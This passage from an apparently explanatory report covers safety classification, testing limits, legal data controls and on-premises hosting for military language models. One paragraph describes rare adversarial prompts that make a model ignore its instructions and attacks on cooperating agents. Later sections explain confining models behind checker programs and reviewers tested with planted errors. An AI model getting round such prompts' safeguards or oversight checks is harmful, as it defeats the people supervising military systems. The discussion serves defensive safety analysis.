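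That works for a valve, because valves wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, but a defect can sit in the code from the start and cause a failure whenever certain conditions arise. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's conclusion that engineers cannot estimate software reliability "in the same manner as hardware". Engineers therefore ask how much control the software has over the hazard, and the standard has five categories for the answer.

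1. Autonomous software controls hazardous hardware, and nobody has a chance to detect a fault and step in.
2. Semi-autonomous software also controls the hardware, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. This category includes displays that call for an immediate, predetermined response from an operator.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions. Several independent mechanisms guard against each hazard.
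4. Influential software produces safety-related information that an operator uses in making decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. Software with no safety impact does none of these things.

Control and severity together determine a criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
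|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, the minimum work that the engineers must do. Index 5 requires no safety work. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires deeper testing and an analysis of the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), by the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, is the services' detailed guide to these tasks.

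A programme that leaves the required tasks unfinished does not automatically have to stop. According to conference slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, the last step is for engineers to reassess the risk using the results of the completed tasks. If the tasks are incomplete, the hazard receives a default risk level, which is high at index 1, serious at index 2 and medium at index 3. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a programme manager may accept a medium risk, but a high risk needs the signature of the service's top acquisition official. The standard therefore allows an unproven component if someone senior signs for the risk.

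### Three uses, three levels

The military does not appear to have published a classification of any language model, but the definitions are clear enough to apply to three typical uses.

Drafting a memo about office parking has no safety impact, so its index is 5. The same chatbot might draft a maintenance instruction, and a wrong bolt tension can bring down an aircraft. That draft is at least influential and the result could be catastrophic, so the index is 3. The standard classifies functions, and a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed function. Whoever approves one for "administrative use" has to either prevent people from using it for tasks such as maintenance instructions or do the work required for index 3.

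If a commander will use an intelligence summary to decide on a strike, the severity is catastrophic because people may die. If the commander also has the original reports and other sources, the model is influential and the index is again 3. If the summary is the main basis for the decision, category 3 fits better and the index is 2, provided that several independent mechanisms would catch an error.

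A language model that controls a weapon gets criticality index 1. Adding an abort button changes its category from autonomous to semi-autonomous, but the table assigns index 1 to both categories when someone could die. The model would move to the less critical index 2 only if the system had independent safeguards against each hazard and required a separate step to complete the command.

At index 1 the engineers must analyse the code. The program that runs a language model is short and ordinary, but billions of parameters determine its answers, and nobody can read them line by line to find the rule that applies to, say, ambulances. The requirements are also a problem, because "summarise these reports correctly" does not specify which omissions count as failures, whereas an engineer can trace "close the valve above 80 degrees" through a design and test it.

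### When "influential" is the wrong label

Classifying software as "influential" lowers the level of proof required because a person makes the decision. If that person does not really check the software's output, the lower level is no longer justified. This is Khlaaf's objection to decision support, put in the terms of a safety standard.

The argument holds against anyone who assigns the label based on an organisation chart. A commander's signature on the strike order doesn't show that the commander could have found the error. In Qazi's trial, doctors did markedly worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted mistakes, even though they had been trained to question it.

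The argument is weaker as a criticism of the standard. Category 3 already requires independent mechanisms, and a reviewer who reads only the model's summary is not independent of the model, so an honest engineer would not count that reviewer. But then no category describes the system well. Category 4 covers systems in which avoiding an accident does not depend on what the operator does with the information, and category 2 was written for alarms and fast displays, not a two-page summary that a staff discusses for an hour. The cautious choice is the category for a system with no reviewer, which for a lethal decision means index 1.

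The choice affects who can accept the risk when a summariser's safety work is unfinished. At index 3, the risk is medium and a programme manager can accept it. At index 1, the risk is high and the decision goes to a much more senior official.

### How much testing would be enough?

If engineers can't analyse a language model's parameters, they might hope to compensate by testing it. Measuring a failure rate seems natural because the model, like hardware, can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

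Suppose that the model fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

By the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs, the 30,000 trials rise to about 47,000. If an expert spends one minute marking each answer, 30,000 trials take 500 hours and 3 million take 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of one person's work.

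Even a limit of one dangerous error per million answers may be too weak, because the standard's probability levels apply to the whole life of an item, not to one answer. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 targeting recommendations a day would make a dangerous error about every 2.7 years. That is three or four errors in a ten-year service life, too many to count as "improbable".

All of these calculations rest on three unsafe assumptions: that the trials are representative, that they are scored correctly, and that the model in service is the one that passed.

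A user can type anything into a language model, and a war produces situations that no exercise included. A model might never fail on familiar cases but fail on 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If testers drew all 30,000 trials from familiar cases, they would find no failures and report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of the cases in the next war were unfamiliar, the real rate would be 1 in 50.

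A failure rate measured on roughly random inputs does not show how often a model will fail against an adversary, who looks for an input that works and then reuses it. If one prompt in ten million makes the model ignore its instructions, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may find it. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which attacks on groups of cooperating agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that basing military systems on commercial models gives enemies more ways to attack them, since anyone can practise on the public version.

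Updating a model's parameters makes it a new model, so strictly speaking the count of trials goes back to zero. Hegseth's January strategy calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. To mark 3 million answers in that time, the department would need about 200 people working eight hours every day. Testers can catch many regressions by reusing old questions and comparing versions, but a few thousand reused questions cannot support a claim of 1 error in a million answers.

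Using a second model to mark the first model's output would save labour, but the model markers in WARBENCH disagreed with human experts in 7 to 15 per cent of the cases checked. A marker that disagrees with experts that often cannot establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Conventional software has a milder form of the same problem. In its guidance on reliable software, the Department of Defense (2023) concedes that limited time and money make it hard to find every root cause during development and testing. It ties the likelihood of a failure to how detectable the defect is, how rigorous the tests are, and whether any controls stand between the failure and its effect. A language model's defects are hard to detect and its tests lack rigor, so a system that uses one must rely heavily on the controls.

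### Who decides what rate is acceptable?

The arithmetic does not show whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, look to the nuclear industry for a precedent. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at the level people routinely accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and the public's representatives decide how much to bear.

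Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable, and have weakened the safety thresholds by citing an arms race with China. They want military AI to meet the thresholds that already apply to other defence systems. They also reject average human performance as the threshold, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably.

The reactor precedent is useful but incomplete, because regulators can count the people living near a reactor and estimate its accident risk, and its operators aren't competing with an enemy on speed. Human performance remains relevant even when it is rejected as a threshold, because a commander still needs to know whether a staff does better with the model or without it. A threshold is most useful earlier, when someone decides whether the military should buy the system at all.

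### What the weapons and AI policies require

The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in US weapons. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. An autonomous weapon must work as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request the operator's input. Most such weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Some are exempt, including some systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. After later changes to a weapon, the developer must test it again to confirm that the safety features still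 work.

The directive covers weapon systems. A chatbot that writes the intelligence report on which a strike is based is not a weapon system, so it can apparently reach a commander without any of these reviews.

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, has a wider scope than the American weapons directive. Part 1, published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including decision support and office tools, so on paper it covers the summariser that the American directive does not. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier systems need approval at a higher level. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate.

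The Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for all military AI in 2020 and followed them with six "Responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 memorandum. The tenets encourage oversight, testing and monitoring but carry less weight than an instruction. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

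According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 that Czyz directed, the January strategy now takes Responsible AI to mean using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This definition concerns who controls the model and adds no evidence that the model works. The strategy also requires the department's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with it, so the other rules may change too.

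### What GAO found

GAO looked at how ten parts of the department were applying the tenets, taking one AI project from each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the answers were as follows:

- Six offices had identified risks in operational use and four had not.
- Four reported that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.
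- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven expected monitoring.

The four offices without identified risks are arguably more worrying than the six with them, which KJZZ presents as a cause for concern. An AI system for military operations almost certainly has some risks, and work under the safety standard starts with finding them. The four projects without matching requirements have a related problem, since testers can't check a system against requirements that haven't been written.

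The survey ran from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and before the new strategy. Some of the projects were at an early stage and, according to EconoTimes, GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the rest. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and expected the true number to be higher. The findings show that such gaps exist, but not how common they are or whether language models have more of them.

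The office that is supposed to close the gaps is short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 posts in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April. A council that shares advice among the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said they had problems during that period that more collaboration could have helped with. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but officials thought they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

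In January, Hegseth defended the priority on speed by saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of some uses, but finding out which ones requires estimating the risks of each. The department leaves those estimates to the components that run the projects, and four of the ten offices in GAO's survey had not identified any operational risks.

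### Confining the model

Many engineers would accept that nobody can prove a language model safe, and would build the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the model. The model gets a narrow task. Ordinary software with fixed rules checks each output, and if an output fails, the system falls back on a method that already works.

A language model might turn a supply officer's request into a convoy route. A conventional program can then check that every road exists on the map, that the bridges can carry the trucks, that the fuel will last and that the route avoids forbidden zones. If any check fails, the officer gets last week's route or plans one by hand. For those hazards, engineers need to prove only that the checking program is correct, and it is short enough to analyse in full.

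The F-16 fighter already protects its pilots in this way. Its collision-avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up if the pilot is about to hit the ground. The system works without any information about why the pilot made the mistake, and it would work equally well with a machine at the controls.

Several barriers also make testing more manageable. Suppose 3,000 trials without a failure show that a model errs less than once in 1,000 answers. Suppose also that reviewers catch all of 60 errors planted among those answers, which shows that they miss fewer than 1 in 20. If they catch the model's real errors equally well, fewer than 1 answer in 20,000 is both wrong and missed. Showing that directly would take about 60,000 trials. That condition is demanding, because a fluent error may be far harder to spot than a planted one, and reviewers who suspect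 a test pay closer attention.

Braga and colleagues, at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, propose such a confined design for their country's armed forces. Each agent can reach only the data and tools its job requires, and every recommendation must include a trail of evidence back to its sources. A person must approve anything that could affect an operational system or a weapon. Agents have the most freedom to query data in administrative work, where they can only write reports. In tactical work they may raise alerts and make suggestions, but a person keeps direct control of weapons. The proposal has no prototype yet.

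The design assigns tiers by level of command, but a safety engineer would object that the severity of an error doesn't depend on command level. The design also classes maintenance data as administrative, which raises the problem of the bolts again.

Their suggested measures for judging a prototype include how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to approve its advice. An override rate of 1 per cent could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that reviewers have stopped reading the advice. Planting errors in the advice would distinguish the two, because reviewers who were still reading would be expected to catch them.

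Confinement works when a program can test the property that matters. A program can check coordinates, weights, fuel and dates. It can also confirm that a quotation appears in the cited document, but not reliably that the quotation supports the conclusion. In the earlier example of vacuum pumps on a ship's manifest, the source check would have passed because the entry was there.

The method fails in a similar way with targets. A program can reject any strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital, but it can't protect a hospital missing from the list or determine whether a man carrying a tube has a rocket or a drainpipe. Identifying the tube would require another fallible classifier or a person with time to look, and the safety of the strike would then depend on that classifier or person.

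Fallbacks also have limits. Returning to manual planning is safe for a convoy that can leave an hour late, but it does not help a crew with one minute to decide whether an aircraft is hostile, and doing nothing may get them killed. Manual skills also fade without use, so a headquarters that has cut its planning staff because the model was quick may not have enough people left who can write a plan when the checks reject all of the model's.

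## What is controlled information, and why does it limit what a model can do?

US law restricts who may see three main classes of defence information: controlled unclassified information, export-controlled technical data and classified information. One document can belong to more than one class. Typing such material into a commercial chatbot sends a copy to another company's computers, which can count as a disclosure even if nobody there reads it.

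### Controlled unclassified information

Before 2010, each federal agency had its own markings for information that was sensitive but not classified. President Obama's Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), replaced this "inefficient, confusing patchwork" with a single system for controlled unclassified information (CUI). The National Archives runs the system and keeps a public registry of the categories. Officials must not designate information as CUI if they have significant doubt about whether it qualifies.

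Controlled unclassified information (CUI) includes personnel files, health records and law enforcement reports, according to *Large Language Models*, an article by DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer expressing his own views. Many technical manuals also qualify. A Defense Department instruction allows staff to handle CUI only on the department's own systems or those of approved contractors.

Contractors have their own rule, the defence contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It covers CUI that the department gives a contractor or that the contractor collects or produces for the contract. The contractor must secure its systems to NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security controls, according to Aprio's *What Are the Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2021). It may use an outside cloud service only if the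 service meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a federal baseline for cloud security. Subcontractors who handle the information have the same duties.

A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting this information has 72 hours to report it. It must also look for evidence of what was exposed and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. An employee who pastes a page of CUI into an unapproved chatbot has probably caused a reportable incident, because a "compromise" includes unintentional disclosure and disclosure that only "may have occurred". An approved cloud provider has to help with the investigation, but an ordinary chatbot company has made no such commitment, so the contractor may be unable to find out what happened to the page.

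### Export-controlled technical data

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military equipment and of the information needed to make or use it. ITAR's definition of technical data, quoted in the University of New Orleans' *Export Definitions*, includes information required for the design, production, operation, repair or maintenance of a defence article. Information in the public domain is exempt. The Commerce Department has separate rules for most other sensitive goods and technology.

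Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access Information* (2022), giving technical data to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to every country where that person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* includes citizens, green-card holders, refugees and companies incorporated in the United States among US persons. An American engineer therefore needs a licence or an exemption to show a controlled drawing to a colleague who is not a US person. The eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* applies the same requirement whether the engineer discloses the data in person, by telephone or electronically.

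Permission also depends on how much the information reveals. A foreign air force that lawfully bought an American aircraft may receive basic maintenance information under an exemption, but information for repairs at a workshop or depot needs specific approval. A chatbot that gives both kinds of information to anyone who logs in cannot comply with these rules.

### Classified information

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels of classified information by the harm that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Disclosing confidential information could damage national security, disclosing secret information could seriously damage it, and disclosing top-secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". To be classified, information must also concern a subject the order lists, such as military plans, intelligence sources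 or the vulnerabilities of a system.

To see a classified document, a reader needs a clearance at the right level, a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a need-to-know, meaning that their official work requires the information. Agencies divide some of the most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Two analysts with top-secret clearances may therefore not be allowed to read each other's files.

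Language models can memorise passages from their training text and repeat them. In *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, a 2025 survey from the Air Force Institute of Technology, Yorkman and Reith found no provably secure way to prevent this. They expect any model trained on classified data to be classified itself. Sharing the model would still be risky, even if only people with top secret clearance could use it. If its training data came from two compartments, it could reveal one compartment's secrets to a user approved only for the other.

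Summaries of classified documents also inherit their restrictions, so whoever writes one must carry the markings over to the new text and list the sources. If a model writes the summary, a person still has to do this, which is difficult when the model doesn't reliably report which documents it used. Leaked information isn't automatically declassified, so it can remain legally secret after it has appeared on a public website and perhaps in a commercial model's training data.

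Allied systems are similar. Britain uses the levels OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and marks some OFFICIAL information as SENSITIVE, its nearest equivalent to CUI. NATO has four levels, from NATO RESTRICTED to COSMIC TOP SECRET. Britain also requires licences to send controlled military technology abroad electronically, but generally has no equivalent of the American deemed export. The United States must protect classified information it receives from an ally at least as strictly as that ally requires.

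### Why a prompt can be a disclosure

Text typed into a chatbot goes to the provider's servers, and the provider may store it, let staff review it or pass it to other companies. DeLaCerda gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that stores its data on servers in China. Shortly after its American launch in January 2025, researchers found a security gap that had exposed more than a million records, including users' prompts.

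If a provider trains a later model on users' prompts, one user's text could in theory appear in an answer to someone else. Some providers let users opt out of this training, but opting out does not make it lawful to enter controlled unclassified information, because the user has still put it on an unapproved system.

Under the ITAR, whether sharing technical data through a model counts as an export depends on who receives the data and where. An engineer in Ohio can send a controlled drawing to an American company's servers in Virginia without the transfer itself being an export, but if a foreign employee of that company then opens the conversation to investigate a complaint, the disclosure to that employee is an export. The engineer usually can't know who is able to open the company's logs.

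### Can encryption solve the export problem?

Since March 2020 the ITAR have contained a provision that looks promising for cloud services. Under section 120.54, as given in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, sending or storing technical data abroad is not an export if all of these conditions hold:

- The data is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it, at a strength at least comparable to the 128-bit version of the Advanced Encryption Standard.
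- Nobody intentionally sends it to, or stores it in, a prohibited country, and it doesn't come from one.

End-to-end encryption here means that the data stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the intended recipient's, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt it. The recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone otherwise authorised to have the data.

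A company can therefore store encrypted drawings on a server in Ireland if it keeps the keys, but it cannot ask a conventional language model on that server to explain them, because the server would have to decrypt them for the model to read. When the State Department wrote the rule, companies asked it to let services decrypt data on the way to the recipient for virus scanning or spell-checking, which needs readable text just as a language model does. The department refused, as its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) records.

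A provider might argue that it is the intended recipient and not a third party. This is plausible if it is an American company that decrypts the prompt inside the United States. The provision could then cover a prompt that crosses foreign networks on its way there. But encryption would protect the prompt only in transit. Once the provider has decrypted it, the ordinary rules apply to everyone who can read it. The Department of State also warned that if an unauthorised person decrypts the data, the original transmission was a controlled event that would have needed approval. An engineer who sent a prompt in good faith could therefore learn later that it was an unlicensed export.

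A customer also cannot rely on a promise from its cloud provider. Several companies asked for protection from liability if their provider had agreed by contract not to store data in prohibited countries. The department declined and said it would judge violations case by case. It also refused to extend the provision to tokenisation, which replaces words or pictures with random stand-ins that only a separate key can reverse, because there was no recognised standard for how well tokenisation had to work.

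The provision can thus help with sending and storing technical data, but it gives no general permission to process that data. It also applies only to exports, so a contractor that satisfies it still has to meet the CUI clause if the drawing is CUI, as many are.

### A military lawyer's two questions

To apply these rules, DeLaCerda advises military lawyers and paralegals to check whether a prompt contains controlled unclassified information (CUI) before they use a language model. If it does, they may use only a model that the Defense Department has approved for CUI. They must also check for any further restrictions from their own service. In 2023, for instance, the Navy recommended that nobody use commercial models for operational work, even without CUI.

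Lawyers must also ask whether the model will keep a client's information confidential. Even if the model is approved for controlled unclassified information (CUI), other people in the department may be able to see earlier prompts or receive answers based on them. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer in a court-martial can belong to the same service and use the same approved chatbot. If the defence lawyer's draft argument influences an answer to the prosecutor, the client has been harmed even though nothing left the network. DeLaCerda therefore wants access controls for individual users, and cites CalibrateAI, an Army pilot for contracting staff, as a system that has them.

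His test is meant for lawyers, but the second question matters elsewhere. For example, a commander investigating a harassment complaint may also share a network with the officer under investigation.

He rejects removing the sensitive details before asking as a solution, because it is often unclear which details are protected. A vague prompt also gets a vague answer, so users are tempted to add facts until they have disclosed what they meant to leave out. This objection is strong for a legal argument, which depends on the facts of the case, but weaker for a request to explain a standard formula. He concedes that avoiding the models altogether may be most prudent in many cases, but expects this to become harder to defend as they improve, since lawyers have a duty to keep up with technology.

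### One question, two models

The rules bar users from giving restricted data to a capable model outside the protected boundary. A model inside the boundary has usually never learned the restricted facts and may invent them.

A mechanic has replaced the coolant pump on a KR-40, a fictitious mobile radar, and wants to know what pressure to set before switching on the transmitter. The restricted manual specified 3.1 bar until several seals burst and a bulletin lowered the figure to 2.4.

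The mechanic can ask a commercial chatbot only a general question about cooling systems in powerful radars. The reply clearly describes how to refill the system and check for leaks, gives 2 to 4 bar as a common pressure range, and refers the mechanic to the manual. This advice is sensible but doesn't include the exact pressure the mechanic needs. If the mechanic pastes in the manual page and the bulletin, the chatbot will probably find the figure of 2.4 bar immediately, but the mechanic will have disclosed CUI and may have made an illegal export.

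On the protected network, the mechanic can name the radar and describe the fault in full, but the model has never had access to the manual or the bulletin. It replies that the correct pressure is 3 bar, "in accordance with section 7.3", and adds a warning about hot coolant. The warning is sound, but the model has made up the figure and the section number. A mechanic who remembers that the old figure was about 3 may take the answer as confirmation and burst another seal.

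With the outside model, the mechanic at least still has to look for the manual, although that model could also have given a false number if the mechanic had named the radar.

Both answers could come from the same model. GenAI.mil runs government editions of leading commercial models, so a model inside the boundary is no longer necessarily weaker than one outside. Weaker models are therefore less of a problem for people with access to the portal. But approving a model to hold restricted documents does not supply it with their contents, so someone still has to provide the right manual and the bulletin that corrects it.

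### When harmless facts become secret together

Aggregation means combining separately harmless facts into something sensitive or classified. The Obama administration's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the normal standard for classification and that no single item reveals.

Suppose a battalion cancels all leave from 3 May, orders lubricant for extreme cold, books a vehicle ship for 9 May and sends six soldiers on a Norwegian course. None of these facts needs to be secret, but together they suggest that the battalion is about to deploy to northern Norway, and that deployment may well be secret.

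Long before language models, officials worried that unclassified facts could reveal a secret when combined. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations, under an earlier order that had the same wording, as FAS quotes it. Classifying compilations remains controversial. FAS's *Classification of Compilations of Information* acknowledges that it might seem obvious that unclassified items should stay unclassified when combined. An enemy who has the same facts can draw the same conclusion. Another document hosted by FAS argues that if a compilation reveals a secret, officials should have classified the items that give it away.

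It is hard to identify in advance which combinations of documents would be revealing. Among 1,000 documents there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, too many for any security officer to review. Until recently, few people had the time to look for revealing combinations either, which gave some practical protection. A model that can search the documents and summarise what they have in common removes much of that protection. Even an ordinary request such as "What is this battalion doing in May?" may lead it to produce a revealing combination.

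A model can therefore create controlled information on a network that isn't approved to hold it. If GenAI.mil produced the answer about Norway from unclassified files, a user who believed it required classification would have to protect it as if it were classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. But the answer would already be on an unclassified system, and the user might not recognise that it was sensitive. Similarly, a contractor might ask an outside chatbot many harmless questions that together amount to controlled information in the provider's logs.

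Blocking every answer that draws on several documents would prevent some of these disclosures, but also most useful summaries. Under the order, officials are not supposed to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need. Someone with the authority to classify has to decide which combinations of information to classify, and a user on the unclassified network may not be cleared to know the reasons.

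## How can a model be run where the restricted data is?

An organisation can run a model inside the protected boundary in four main ways. It can use a commercial cloud that the government has approved, a supplier's closed model on an air-gapped network (one with no connection to outside networks), an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own servers, or a small model on a laptop or other field device. More isolation gives the organisation more control over its data, but usually also means an older or weaker model.

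| Arrangement | Data it may hold | Who runs it | Models available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved cloud | Up to the cloud's Impact Level, such as CUI at Level 5 | The supplier, under government rules | Commercial models with government approval |
| Closed model behind an air gap | Up to the network's classification | The government or a cleared supplier | Whatever the supplier agrees to install |
| Open-weight model on own servers | Up to the servers' approved level | The organisation | Any permitted model that fits the hardware |
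| Small model on a field device | Up to the device's approved level | The unit | Models small enough for a laptop or phone |

### A cloud the government has approved

GenAI.mil, which is approved for CUI but not classified information, works this way. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which designs nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, gives its staff similar managed access to commercial models. They may enter CUI but not classified or personal data. Personnel and health records are often CUI themselves, so a service that accepts CUI may still exclude some kinds of it.

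Approval takes time. Myshatyn (2025), the AI architect of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, said in a talk summarised as *Government Agents* that federal editions of commercial products sometimes arrive a year late. He advised companies to build on the few cloud services available at Impact Level 5, because a product that depends on other services cannot move to that level. Export rules and limits on where data may be stored can also prevent the laboratory from buying a product.

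### A supplier's model behind an air gap

To use a closed model on classified data, an agency needs the supplier to install it on a classified network. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes an early case in which the CIA adopted a Microsoft model in an air-gapped cloud. NNSA (2025), the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3 and said that researchers at the agency's laboratories share Venado.

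The laboratory has to trust OpenAI not to have trained anything harmful into the model, and OpenAI has to trust the laboratory with parameters that a rival would value highly. Once the model is installed, the supplier may lose control over it, as the California court found with Claude, but it still decides whether to provide the next version.

Although OpenAI was a willing supplier, o3 was no longer new when Los Alamos announced it. The model had been public for four months, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, according to release dates compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

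### An open-weight model on one's own servers

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model can install it without a supplier. *On-Premises Generative AI* (2023) introduced OnPrem.LLM, a free toolkit from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the US government. The toolkit let analysts question their own documents on their own machines, and IDA promised "no risk of data leakage", even behind ordinary corporate firewalls.

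The toolkit does not guarantee that prompts stay on local machines. Its developer, Maiya (2025), still prefers local models for sensitive data in *Generative AI for FFRDCs*, but the software can now also send prompts to commercial clouds. In his sample code, a user switches from a local model to Anthropic's by changing one line. That line would fail on an air-gapped network, but on an ordinary office network it could send a restricted document to another company.

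The network therefore has to block such traffic, whatever the software is called. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reached the same conclusion at University Hospital Bonn, where local models serve more than 10,000 employees. The hospital segmented its network, filtered outgoing traffic and monitored whether the isolation held.

Los Alamos also hosts its own models. Myshatyn and Sandoval, in *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Los Alamos National Laboratory*, explain that staff regularly need CUI, export-controlled data and unclassified nuclear information that the law protects, and that the laboratory would not wait for commercial services to gain federal approval. They also feared that an attack on a cloud provider could leave staff without AI tools and with no way to restore them, a risk that would remain even if the law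 allowed every document into the cloud.

At Livermore, staff can use centrally hosted open-weight models in three network zones, each with its own classification limit. The same Llama model can therefore be used on classified files in one zone but not in another. Staff who need an unusual model may host it themselves on the laboratory's computers, but they then have to maintain it and check that the laboratory still approves it.

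### How much memory a model needs

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) argued that armed forces could not deploy these models locally and would have to rent commercial cloud services or build a private cloud comparable in size to Microsoft's. Livermore's hardware suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for medium-sized models.

The memory that a model's parameters need, in bytes, is

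number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory to store them at 16 bits per parameter, or 35 GB at 4 bits. According to LLNL's *Bulletin 583*, the laboratory ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on two 80 GB graphics cards in one zone and on four in its Secure Compute Facility. If it stored the parameters at 16 bits, the two cards would have about 20 GB left and the four would have about 180 GB.

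The model uses the remainder as working memory. For every token in a conversation, each of Llama 3.3's 80 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 ≈ 330,000 bytes, or 0.33 MB per token.

The two-card system accepts up to 64,000 tokens, which would take about 21 GB, roughly all the memory left after loading the model. The four-card system accepts 110,000 tokens, which would take about 36 GB, and has room for about five conversations of that length at once. Hardware that easily holds a model may therefore still have too little memory for many people at a headquarters to use it at the same time.

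Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but all the parameters still have to be in memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. Storing all of them at 16 bits each takes 470 GB, which requires six of Livermore's cards, not counting working memory.

Compression greatly reduces the memory a model needs. LLNL's *Bulletin 596* lists gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released with most of its parameters stored at about 4 bits each. It needs roughly 60 GB, less than half of what Llama needs at 16 bits, even though Llama has far fewer parameters. *MITRA* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists that runs a 7.2-billion-parameter model on a single 15 GB card. The model's parameters take up 3.6 GB at 4 bits, compared with the 14.4 GB they would need at 16 bits, which would almost fill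 the card.

Compression rounds the parameters, which can make the answers worse. The smallest Llama model in WARBENCH lost about three-quarters of its legal compliance when compressed. Rounding generally harms large models less, but nobody appears to have published a test comparing a large model's performance on military tasks before and after compression. A unit should test the compressed version it will use, because the published score may be for the uncompressed one.

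### A model on a laptop

A model on a field device keeps working if an enemy cuts the network or destroys the data centre. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe a model that their company, EdgeRunner AI, developed by further training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on military material. At 4 bits each, 20 billion parameters need about 10 GB, which fits on a good laptop.

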